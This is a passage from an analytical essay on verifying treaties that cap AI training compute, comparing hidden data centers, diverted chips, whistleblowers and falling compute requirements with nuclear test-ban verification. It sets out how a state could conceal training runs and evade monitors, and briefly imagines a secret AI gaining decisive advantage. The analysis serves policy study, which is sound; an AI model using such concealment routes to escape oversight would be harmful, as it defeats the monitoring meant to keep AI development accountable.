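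Construction is much more visible. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables this site would need. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transponder. The capsules would probably come from a shipyard able to build submarine hulls, and only 14 to 17 countries have one. Repair ships would then have to keep returning to the same patch of sea. The cable could escape notice if a state laid it before monitoring began, or if it looked like part of an ordinary commercial project.

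Taken together, these obstacles lead Teague and colleagues to rate the seabed as a much harder route than the alternatives on land.

### Underground, or inside an ordinary factory

In a mine or an excavated cavern, technicians can walk to a broken connection. Servers can arrive by truck with other freight, and the digging can pass for mining or civil engineering. An ordinary industrial building is even simpler, since deliveries and workers coming and going would not attract attention. Teague and colleagues concede that either kind of site may be easier to detect than an underwater one once it is built, but think the easier construction makes up for this.

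They argue this by comparison and did not study land sites the way they studied the sea. There is no public estimate of what an underground data center would cost, no calculation of its heat signal, and no known case of monitors finding or missing a hidden one. Scher and Thiergart add only that methods for spotting underground construction may not distinguish digging for a data center from other digging.

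An underground site with 100,000 H100s would still need about 140 megawatts of power and would release the same amount as heat into nearby air or water. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might power such a site off the grid. But few states can build naval reactors, and those that can would have to keep a second project secret, with its own specialists and fuel.

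The cost probably wouldn't stop a large state. In the Supermicro smuggling case, servers cost about $17,600 per H100e, roughly half the full cost per H100e at Meta's site. At those prices, a site with 100,000 H100e would cost about $1.8 billion for servers and $1.5 billion for everything else. If secrecy tripled the cost of everything else, the total would rise from $3.3 billion to $6.3 billion. The tripling is a guess, but a major military power could afford even a much higher multiple.

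### How many chips could a state hold back?

Under a treaty that controls new chips, an evader's one good opportunity is to divert chips before the treaty starts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, estimates how many diverted chips a state could keep. It is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and postpone superintelligence until 2040. Larsen, Dean and colleagues present the scenario mainly as a recommendation, which they call Plan A, but they intend the consequences they describe as predictions.

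The most quoted figure from this work is that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives the reasoning. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and the countries could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites and let the other's auditors in. The monitoring equipment for those sites would take another year or two to develop.

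The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China would end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. This assumes that China competently diverts chips starting one year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out the plan just as competently. Alexander's 1.5% is therefore close to the worst case.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the stock at the end of 2025. The range is then 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The supplement's median was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States later finds the project. In the part of the scenario about a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, or one in every 400 worldwide.

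These estimates depend on much better accounting than exists today. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about 5% of the world's chips would remain unaccounted for even after more research. The AI Futures Project's range implies a rate between about a fiftieth and a quarter of that, although the two figures measure slightly different things because one evader would not own all the missing chips. Access to company records could make such accounting possible, but nobody has tried it on a country that was resisting.

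The supplement also counts chips as hidden if China can take them without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might well have strong suspicions about such chips. The dispute over the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020 has shown that a government can suspect a violation for years without being able to prove it to others.

The secret project's half a million H100e would also need about 440 megawatts if they used power at the same rate as Meta's site in Utah, which uses 133 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.9 kilowatts per H100e. The chips of 2029 will need less power per H100e, but even if they needed only a third as much, the site would draw about as much as the underwater facility, and it would have to do so for years.

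### Does a small share of the chips mean slow progress?

The secret project in the scenario could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days, so it would have more than enough chips to break any of the proposed limits. The AI Futures Project argues that those chips would not be enough to win. It expects the most dangerous period to begin when AI systems do most AI research, and it expects a project with few chips to move through that period slowly.

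Larsen (2026) estimates in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, that a developer with a tenth of the computing power would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Alexander reports that the group concluded hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage.

One reader doubted that the secret project would take until around 2044 to reach superintelligence, since the pause begins in 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced it. A member of the team replied that the project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents in a world with 200 million, half of which are used for AI research.

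Larsen's estimate makes the delay plausible. If every tenfold cut in computing power slows progress by a factor of six, then:

slowdown = 6^(log10 of the ratio in computing power)

A slowdown of 14 corresponds to about 30 times less computing power. Thirty times 500,000 H100e is 15 million, a believable size for one leading company in that world. But the result is very sensitive to the factor of six. With a factor of 8, the same 30-fold disadvantage would stretch one year's work to about 22 years. With 3.5, the work would take about six years, and the evader would finish well before the scenario's treaty ends.

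Better algorithms could shorten the delay further. The plan makes all AI research public, so a secret project could use every published advance. The team accepts this, so it wants legal progress to come mostly from adding chips, which the secret project can't copy. Another critic asked what would stop hidden researchers from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. The critic also noted that a human brain may perform the equivalent of only about 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly one H100. If so, 1.5 million H100e are far more than intelligence requires in principle. Nobody knows how to write such an efficient program, but a count of hidden chips limits an evader only as long as that remains true.

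Other readers thought the project exaggerated the danger. One argued that governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty would not want to cheat, that espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose a secret project, and that the other side would then bomb it. A skeptic answered that fear doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because two governments that fear AI may agree on a stricter limit, but each would still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it.

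None of these numbers, including the 70%, comes from a measurement. Larsen writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. One team member thinks the United States would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e, but is less sure of this than of the argument about slow progress.

### The people who must keep silent

A hidden data center needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them could reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden AI research and ranks whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects, based on an informal judgment of costs and benefits. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include whistleblower protection and two would track where AI researchers work.

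Tracking the people who matter for frontier AI is conceivable because there are so few. Scher thinks they number in the thousands or tens of thousands, though a count that included every software engineer would reach tens of millions. If several hundred leading researchers in one country stopped publishing and changed jobs at the same time, an intelligence agency might notice.

The arithmetic of secrecy resembles that of many small sites. Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident. The chance that it stays secret for a year is:

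0.999^(number of people)

That is 90% for 100 people, 37% for 1,000 and 5% for 3,000. Real people vary more than this and influence one another. A government can choose loyal staff, keep them in one place and not tell most of them what their work is for. But a single resentful manager may be a greater risk than hundreds of electricians.

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers, but Soviet spies worked inside it. A rival's intelligence service may therefore know about a project that the public does not. But informants can be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some described weapons programs that did not exist. A treaty monitor who relied on human sources would need a way to check their reports, which usually means an inspection.

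Chip smuggling offers more recent evidence. Indictments and press reports describe a little under half of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China, and many of these reports appeared only after the chips had arrived.

Governments could do more to encourage informants. Scher suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Asylum may matter more than money, because an engineer who reports a secret military laboratory usually can't go on living at home, unlike an employee who reports a bank to an American regulator.

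The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question a facility's staff. It also allows short-notice inspections of any site, which the inspected country can't refuse. No country has ever requested one, which suggests that governments are reluctant to use this power.

Better lie detectors would make interviews far more useful. The AI Futures Project relies partly on such detectors to explain why both countries are confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. The CIA and the National Security Agency currently require all their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these tests work for screening.

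### When AI does the work

AI could reduce the number of people who need to know. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. A government could run as many copies as its chips allow, and replacing researchers with them would remove the risk of those researchers defecting or complaining to their families. In the example, cutting the staff from 1,000 to 100 would raise the chance of keeping the secret for a year from 37% to 90%. But someone would still have to replace failed parts, at least until robots can do it.

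*Espionage in Our AI Future*, a 2026 article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will nevertheless become more important. It expects AI to make technical intelligence cheap and widely available, produce large amounts of disinformation, and perhaps weaken the security of electronic communications, so a trusted person inside a project would be more valuable. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign spies will operate, so such a person may become harder to recruit and meet.

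A ban would discourage many researchers from taking part. Scher speculatively estimates that it would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This applies mainly to companies and individuals who fear prosecution, because people working on a secret government project would have no reason to fear their own police.

### Would the model be worth having?

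A treaty would probably not take away the AI models people already have; Scher and colleagues, for example, want to preserve current applications. They estimate that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would use only twice as much. Unless the evader also had better methods or data, a month of training on 10,000 secret chips would produce a model little better than those already free to download.

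A run of 10^26 FLOP would be more useful to the evader, since it would use about 20 times as much computation as gpt-oss-120B. How useful depends on when the limit starts. Epoch AI earlier projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If governments agreed on a limit in 2030 and left those models in use, the evader would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret run of that size to reproduce what many developers already had.

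The hidden project would also be small compared with what a state could do openly. Epoch AI estimates that a national AI project in the United States could assemble about 27 million H100e and perform between 1 × 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, at least a thousand times as much as the 10^26 run. A state that expects the treaty to collapse might gain more from preparing to build quickly than from a secret run.

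A developer needs computing power for experiments as well as for the final run. According to research that Scher cites, developers found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100-equivalent chips. No known method could reliably find clusters that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers also have to test them at large scale. If a hidden team reserved half of its 10,000 chips for experiments, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 578 days instead of 289.

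The evader then has to use the model without revealing it. Running it takes more hidden chips. Some uses, such as planning a cyberattack or advising weapons designers, could stay secret for a long time, but others would not. One reader who doubted the AI Futures Project's fears argued that other countries would very likely notice if a secret AI had to build robots, more computing power and drone armies to change the balance of power. The reader made an exception for a superintelligence strong enough to need no industrial build-up.

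A hidden run on a modest cluster is therefore most attractive when the limit is strict and the evader has made real progress on training methods. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, everyone else has to stop far below what 10,000 chips can do in a year, but the same chips can't reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP within Rahman's two years.

### A different bargain from the nuclear tester's

Hiding a training run mainly makes it slower. An evader with enough patience and spare parts can eventually exceed any limit on total computation. A state hiding a nuclear test, by contrast, could probably conceal no more than one or two kilotons, even with a good salt cavity, and waiting longer would not raise that limit.

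Nuclear tests and training runs also leave the evader in different positions when something goes wrong. If a nuclear device yields twice as much as planned, seismometers record the larger explosion within minutes. Developers can stop and resume a training run, and they save copies of the unfinished model along the way. If inspectors arrived after eight of the nine and a half months that a 10^26 run takes on 10,000 chips, they could seize the chips, but the evader might already have stored a nearly finished model elsewhere.

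An evader also has more to gain from a hidden training run than from a hidden nuclear test if the resulting AI model is clearly better than the ones everyone else is allowed to use. The model's owner can use it the same day, whereas a nuclear test produces information about a weapon that the state still has to build and deliver. The National Research Council expected little military gain from tests small enough to hide.

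The penalty for an evader who is caught is mostly undecided. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how to respond to a violation and what response would be severe enough to deter one. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project. The AI Futures Project goes further and proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power. Under its plan, an exposed evader could lose all its declared chips as well as the hidden ones. For a country with millions of H100e, that would be a far greater loss than the secret site alone.

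## Does a run of a given capability become harder to see each year?

A one-kiloton explosion in the rock at Lop Nor shakes the ground as hard today as it would have in 1996. But AI developers want a model with certain abilities, not a fixed amount of computation such as 10^26 FLOP, and the electricity needed to train such a model falls every year. Better training methods reach the same abilities with fewer FLOP, and newer chips use less electricity per FLOP.

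### How fast the required computation falls

Measuring the improvement in methods, usually called algorithmic efficiency, requires comparing models from different years. This is difficult because most tests are too hard for the early models or too easy for the later ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, to place model capability and test difficulty on a single numerical scale. A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty.

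They then assumed this relation between capability and computation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying the computation by:

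e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the FLOP one year later. The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only four models per family. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly saving, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one. The full range is from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

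An earlier paper led by Ho (2024) estimated that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that progress by removing known innovations from small models one at a time. Their reconstruction gives a reduction of about 2.1-fold a year.

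At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly computation requirements fall for developers matching a capability that someone else has already reached. This is the rate that matters most for an evader who wants last year's capabilities. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the analysis tracks the smallest amount of computation that had so far reached each score on an index of ten tests. The median reduction was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, but results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The author's own forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

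A critic replied that such a wide range of results showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models look better partly because developers tune them to the tests. Yet the critic also forecast that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or almost 13-fold. Both sides agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

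### The shrinking run

The second trend is better established. Pilz and colleagues found that the computation leading AI supercomputers perform per watt grew 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. If a run always lasts 29 days, the two trends multiply:

power after t years = 140 MW ÷ (6 × 1.34)^t

This gives 17 megawatts after one year and about 2 megawatts after two years. The table repeats the calculation for the rival estimates. Its last column shows when the run falls to ten megawatts, near the limit of reliable satellite searches.

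| Estimate | Yearly saving in FLOP | Power after one year | After two years | Reaches 10 MW after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 50 MW | 18 MW | 2.6 years |
| The 2024 paper | 3-fold | 35 MW | 9 MW | 1.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 17 MW | 2 MW | 1.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 7 MW | 0.3 MW | 0.9 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 MW | 0.02 MW | 0.6 years |

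On any of these estimates, the run's power draw falls below ten megawatts within three years. If methods stopped improving, better chips alone would take about nine years to reduce it that far. The starting figure of 140 megawatts also assumes H100s. The more efficient GB200s would draw less power, which would make the run harder to detect from the start.

Chip records also become less useful. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a run that would leave 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) missing from the records today would leave about 17,000 missing after one year and 2,800 after two. Monitors would have to find that smaller gap in a growing world stock of chips.

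### Do the savings reach a small run?

Ho and colleagues assume that a new method saves the same share of computation at every scale, but say they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues found strong evidence against that assumption. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a tenfold gain in their small experiments, and for less than a hundredfold gain in total after adding estimates from other research.

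Most of the missing gain came from methods that help more as runs grow, mainly the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extended to the larger runs of 2023, this trend explains most of the 22,000-fold figure. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters.

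The result offers a monitor only limited reassurance, because "small" refers to total computation and an evader could still get nearly the full benefit of today's methods. After two years at the sixfold rate, the example run would still take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 200 times the level at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain in the thousands.

Future savings are less certain because each year's new methods would have to shrink a run that earlier methods had already made smaller. If the second year's saving were threefold instead of sixfold, the run would need about 4 megawatts after two years instead of 2.

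A treaty could also slow the rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat spending on computation as a source of better methods, so in their model slower growth in spending also slows improvement in methods. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable methods look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers without large computers might never recognize their value.

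However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) plausibly suggests that under a lasting limit, developers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Whitfill and colleagues' model also assumes that there is no runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. A compute limit would probably slow the shrinking of the run needed for a given capability at first, but past rates are a poor guide to what happens once every researcher has a reason to work on small runs.

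### Can an evader get the newest methods and chips?

Better software reduces a run's power needs more than newer chips do. An evader limited to chips hidden before a treaty would lose the 1.34-fold yearly gain from newer chips but keep the savings from software. At the sixfold rate, the example run would need 23 megawatts after one year and 4 after two.

Methods are easier to copy than chips, but companies don't share every method. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading developer may hold back its data and algorithms, or find improvements that work only with its own models and hardware. Developers with less computing power would then catch up more slowly, though they would still gain from whatever the field shares.

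Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN gives a rough idea of how much computation such secrets could save. He guesses that pretraining methods that became available in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also a guess, a developer with those methods could match it with 10^26. On 10,000 H100e, the run would take 289 days instead of 2.4 years. A state with good spies might do better to target the methods than the chips.

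The AI Futures Project's plan for public AI research would remove this obstacle. backslashN notes that the plan treats publication as safe because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use the results. Since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may soon be. Another reader concluded that the plan's pause could not last as long as intended. Nesov answered that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities take, which nobody in the discussion could say.

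### Learning from a finished model

An evader can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. The better model supplies worked answers that would otherwise be expensive to produce. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation, so any saving from distillation would come on top of their sixfold figure. MIRI's analysis includes distilled models, which may partly explain why its estimates are so much higher, but it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of other improvements.

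A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that cheap distillation would make the findings less alarming, because someone must first pay for the larger model. That would reassure a monitor if an evader had to train the larger model in secret, but under a treaty that leaves existing models in use, the evader could download one whose expensive training run took place legally years before. The argument is stronger for an evader who wants to get ahead of everyone else, because there would be no better model to distill.

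Some methods that save computation in training require more when the model is used. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, but such models need much more computation for each answer. An evader could train such a model at a small site and then need a larger site to use it widely.

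### The largest sites keep growing

While the computation needed for a given capability falls, companies spend more to reach the next one. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3-fold a year, or between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold allowing for errors in the data. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together, these trends imply that computation per watt at these sites grew about 1.4-fold a year, close to the rate that Pilz and colleagues found.

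In November 2026 the largest site was Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A run that needed all of New Carlisle would be impossible to miss. A developer could match that run's capability on ten megawatts about 2.2 years later at the sixfold rate, or about 4.5 years later at Gundlach and colleagues' rate. Each doubling of the original run's power adds about four months to the 2.2 years.

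If the newest models need conspicuous sites, this suggests that a monitor could notice their training but miss runs that produce the same abilities a few years later. But Epoch AI cautions that a company may not use its largest data center as a single training cluster. A site with a million H100e could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days, and much of its capacity may be used to serve customers or run experiments. An evader may therefore need only a small fraction of the company's hardware to match its best model.

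Growth in the size of the largest site may also pause. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when much larger sites in Iowa and Louisiana should bring the maximum size back to its trend. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading system of 2030 would need nine gigawatts if growth continued, more than any existing industrial facility uses. If companies spread training over several locations instead, the size of the largest site will be a less reliable indicator of the size of the largest run.

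### A target that stays still

Each station added to the test-ban network makes a given explosion easier to detect for as long as the station operates, and better analysis, such as Kitov's waveform search, also brings a lasting improvement. Nuclear monitors would face the same problem as AI monitors if a device that shook the ground like one kiloton this year shook it like 124 tons next year and 15 tons the year after. By then the signal would be well below the 90 tons that the network reliably detects in Asia.

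Data center monitoring is improving too, with fuller catalogs and sharper thermal cameras. At the sixfold rate, however, monitors would have to find sites using an eighth as much power as the year before to keep detecting runs of a given capability. Sharper cameras can't make up for this indefinitely, because a one-megawatt data center has the same cooling equipment as a supermarket.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computation needed for a violation falls. Tracking new chips remains more effective because an inspector can follow each chip whatever the limit is. But it would not cover ordinary graphics cards, which they warn smaller runs could eventually use.

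### What a fixed limit would miss

If a treaty banned runs above 10^25 FLOP and never changed that limit, developers who obeyed it could still advance by roughly the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 every two years. That step was about 0.55 units of capability, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise capability at a fixed amount of computation by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5).

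To keep covering the same capability, the limit would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. A month-long run at the two-year limit takes about 280 H100s and 0.4 megawatts. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this decline by starting approval and monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which their ban begins. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to match a run at the ban level would fall below the monitored range in about two and a half years.

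A limit on a single run also does not cover improvements to an existing model. Epoch AI counts distillation among the sources of progress that rules often leave out. Two of the draft treaties try to cover such work. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the one by Scher and colleagues would ban post-training (further training after pretraining) above 10^23 FLOP, while the one by Miotti and colleagues would require a license for changes that make a model more capable, however much computation they use.

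OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each company would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models better. Such a limit would stay current as methods improved, because it applies to the result of pretraining rather than the computation used. But Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would miss the gains from that stage. Measuring loss also requires access to the model, which an evader would not provide.

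## How much certainty does a limit need, and how early?

Satellites can miss a site with 1,000 AI chips, and seismometers can miss a nuclear test with a yield of a few tons. A state that signs a limit on AI training or nuclear testing therefore has to accept some chance that another state will cheat undetected. Governments decide how much of this risk is acceptable, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how much that was.

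### Three inspections or seven

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

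The American figure then came down in steps. President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in a letter published by the American Presidency Project that the United States had gone from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten. He had hoped that the Soviet Union would raise its own figure of two or three in return. A misunderstanding made this harder, because the Soviet government seems to have thought that the United States would accept two to four. Kennedy replied that his negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned no number except eight to ten. The State Department's *276. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that American diplomats were still preparing to deny the lower figure in April 1963.

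The concessions also made the American numbers look arbitrary. The United States tied its quota to the number of tremors it could not identify. In January 1963 the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko objected that the earlier quota must have had no foundation, because the Americans had since cut it in half, according to the State Department's *162. Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. In February the United States lowered its quota to seven. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, while Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying.

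American officials argued for seven inspections because the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock, said that advances in seismology had made the demand look unwarranted. Seismology mattered because reducing the number of unexplained tremors would make each inspection more likely to find a test. Suppose that 50 Soviet tremors a year remained unexplained, that one was a secret test, and that inspectors chose among them at random. Seven inspections would have a 14% chance of including the test, and three would have a 6% chance. If better instruments reduced the unexplained tremors to ten, three inspections would have a 30% chance. Repeated cheating would also be riskier. With five tests among the 50 tremors, seven inspections would have a 55% chance of including at least one, and three would have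 a 28% chance.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each government's number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert. He adds that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors proposed a compromise of a fixed number of inspections spread over seven years. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported that the number was believed to be 30, or slightly more than four a year. On July 15 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. They answered that they would still prefer a complete ban but would accept one that covered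 only the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans.

The treaty needed no inspections because it left out underground tests, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Both countries could therefore keep testing underground, and the National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making such tests routine. An AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can easily see would carry a similar risk, because developers could move their work to smaller sites or to kinds of training it left out.

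### Catching what matters, in time

American officials later adopted a more practical standard, known as effective verification. A monitor doesn't have to catch every violation to meet it, only those large enough to matter, and it has to catch them early enough for the other side to respond before the violator benefits. The timing condition is:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

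The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar aim for civilian nuclear programs. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, written with James McKeon) describes that aim as timely detection when a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material.

The test-ban network does fairly well by this standard. The tests it misses would probably bring little military gain, and it detects larger ones long before a state could turn the results into usable weapons. But proving that a test took place can take longer than detecting it, and the dispute over the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 is still unsettled.

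The standard is harder to apply to AI because nobody has settled which violations matter. The proposed bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that proving a model was trained with less than a given amount of computation does not show that the limit addresses the danger that worried governments. A developer also benefits from a violation sooner, because it can use a model on the day training ends.

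### How long a monitor has to act

| | Underground nuclear test | 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Drilling a shaft or hollowing out a cavity | Building a data center, often for more than a year |
| Duration | Less than a second | 29 days |
| First remote evidence of the event | An automatic list within about an hour, reviewed within days | Heat and power use from the first day, which may not identify training |
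| Last chance to prevent or stop it | Before the detonation | The last day of training |
| Physical evidence afterward | A cavity, radioactive rock and sometimes xenon | Chips that look the same as before |

The long construction period gives useful warning only if the data center itself breaks the treaty. Even then, the equipment that identifies it may appear only months before it opens. If the treaty allows the data center, a monitor can't tell from its construction whether the owner will later use it for a forbidden run.

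At a declared site, a monitor's warning time depends on how often it checks what the chips are doing. Suppose that companies publish a summary of their computing every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, and auditors need another week to find a violation. The auditors would then find a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s within three weeks, leaving about eight days to stop it. The same run would take about two weeks on the 199,000 H100-equivalents at Google's Omaha site, finishing before the auditors had read the first summary, and about three days on a million H100-equivalents.

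A higher limit gives monitors more time because a run takes longer to reach it. On a million H100-equivalents, a run takes 29 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with three days for 10^26. But a higher limit also lets developers legally train more capable models. Governments that want a low limit therefore need nearly continuous checks at the largest sites, or some way to prevent the chips from being used in a large run.

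The owner of a training run can pause it, which gives the monitor an advantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a monitor with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, and then demand a temporary pause of the chips or impose partial penalties. If the owner is innocent, the run can resume from its last saved copy. For a site that cost $3.3 billion and lasts five years, each day of pause wastes about $1.8 million of hardware life, plus whatever the delay costs the business. That is expensive but recoverable, so governments could agree to pause a run on weaker evidence than they would need for sanctions or an attack.

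### What is left to find afterward

A state cannot move the cavity that a nuclear test leaves underground, and the radioactive rock there remains as evidence long after the xenon has decayed.

A finished model is much easier to move. The owner could copy a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, or carry it out on a drive. Seizing the data center would not remove the copy. A monitor who later found the model would still have to work out which chips had trained it and when.

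Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing this with security strong enough to keep a model's parameters from leaving the data center, combined with close monitoring of the building. That could work at a declared site whose owner cooperates, but a state running a secret site would have no reason to install such a system.

A treaty can also require owners to create evidence. Under the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, owners would declare their models, training data, code and intermediate results through technology that keeps them confidential, and inspectors would check those declarations. The treaty could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, as nuclear agreements sometimes do. If a file were missing, inspectors would then only have to show that the owner was required to keep it, not that it recorded a forbidden run.

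### What outsiders can establish alone

Some treaties have worked without inspections. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on national technical means, a state's own remote sensors. Satellites can count missiles because missiles are large and their purpose is clear. A treaty that limited the number and size of large data centers could rely on satellites in much the same way.

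A limit on what those data centers compute needs more than that. Wasil and colleagues think national technical means can find large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use, imports and financial transactions, but have limited ability to detect violations in software or overcome determined concealment. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that states can learn the broad shape of each other's activities, such as investments in computing and power, without permission, but have no reliable way to learn the details of each other's computations.

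Harack and colleagues base their proposals on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, that better methods may greatly increase what a given amount of computing power can do, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still need to cover. On those assumptions, monitoring only the largest buildings is not enough.

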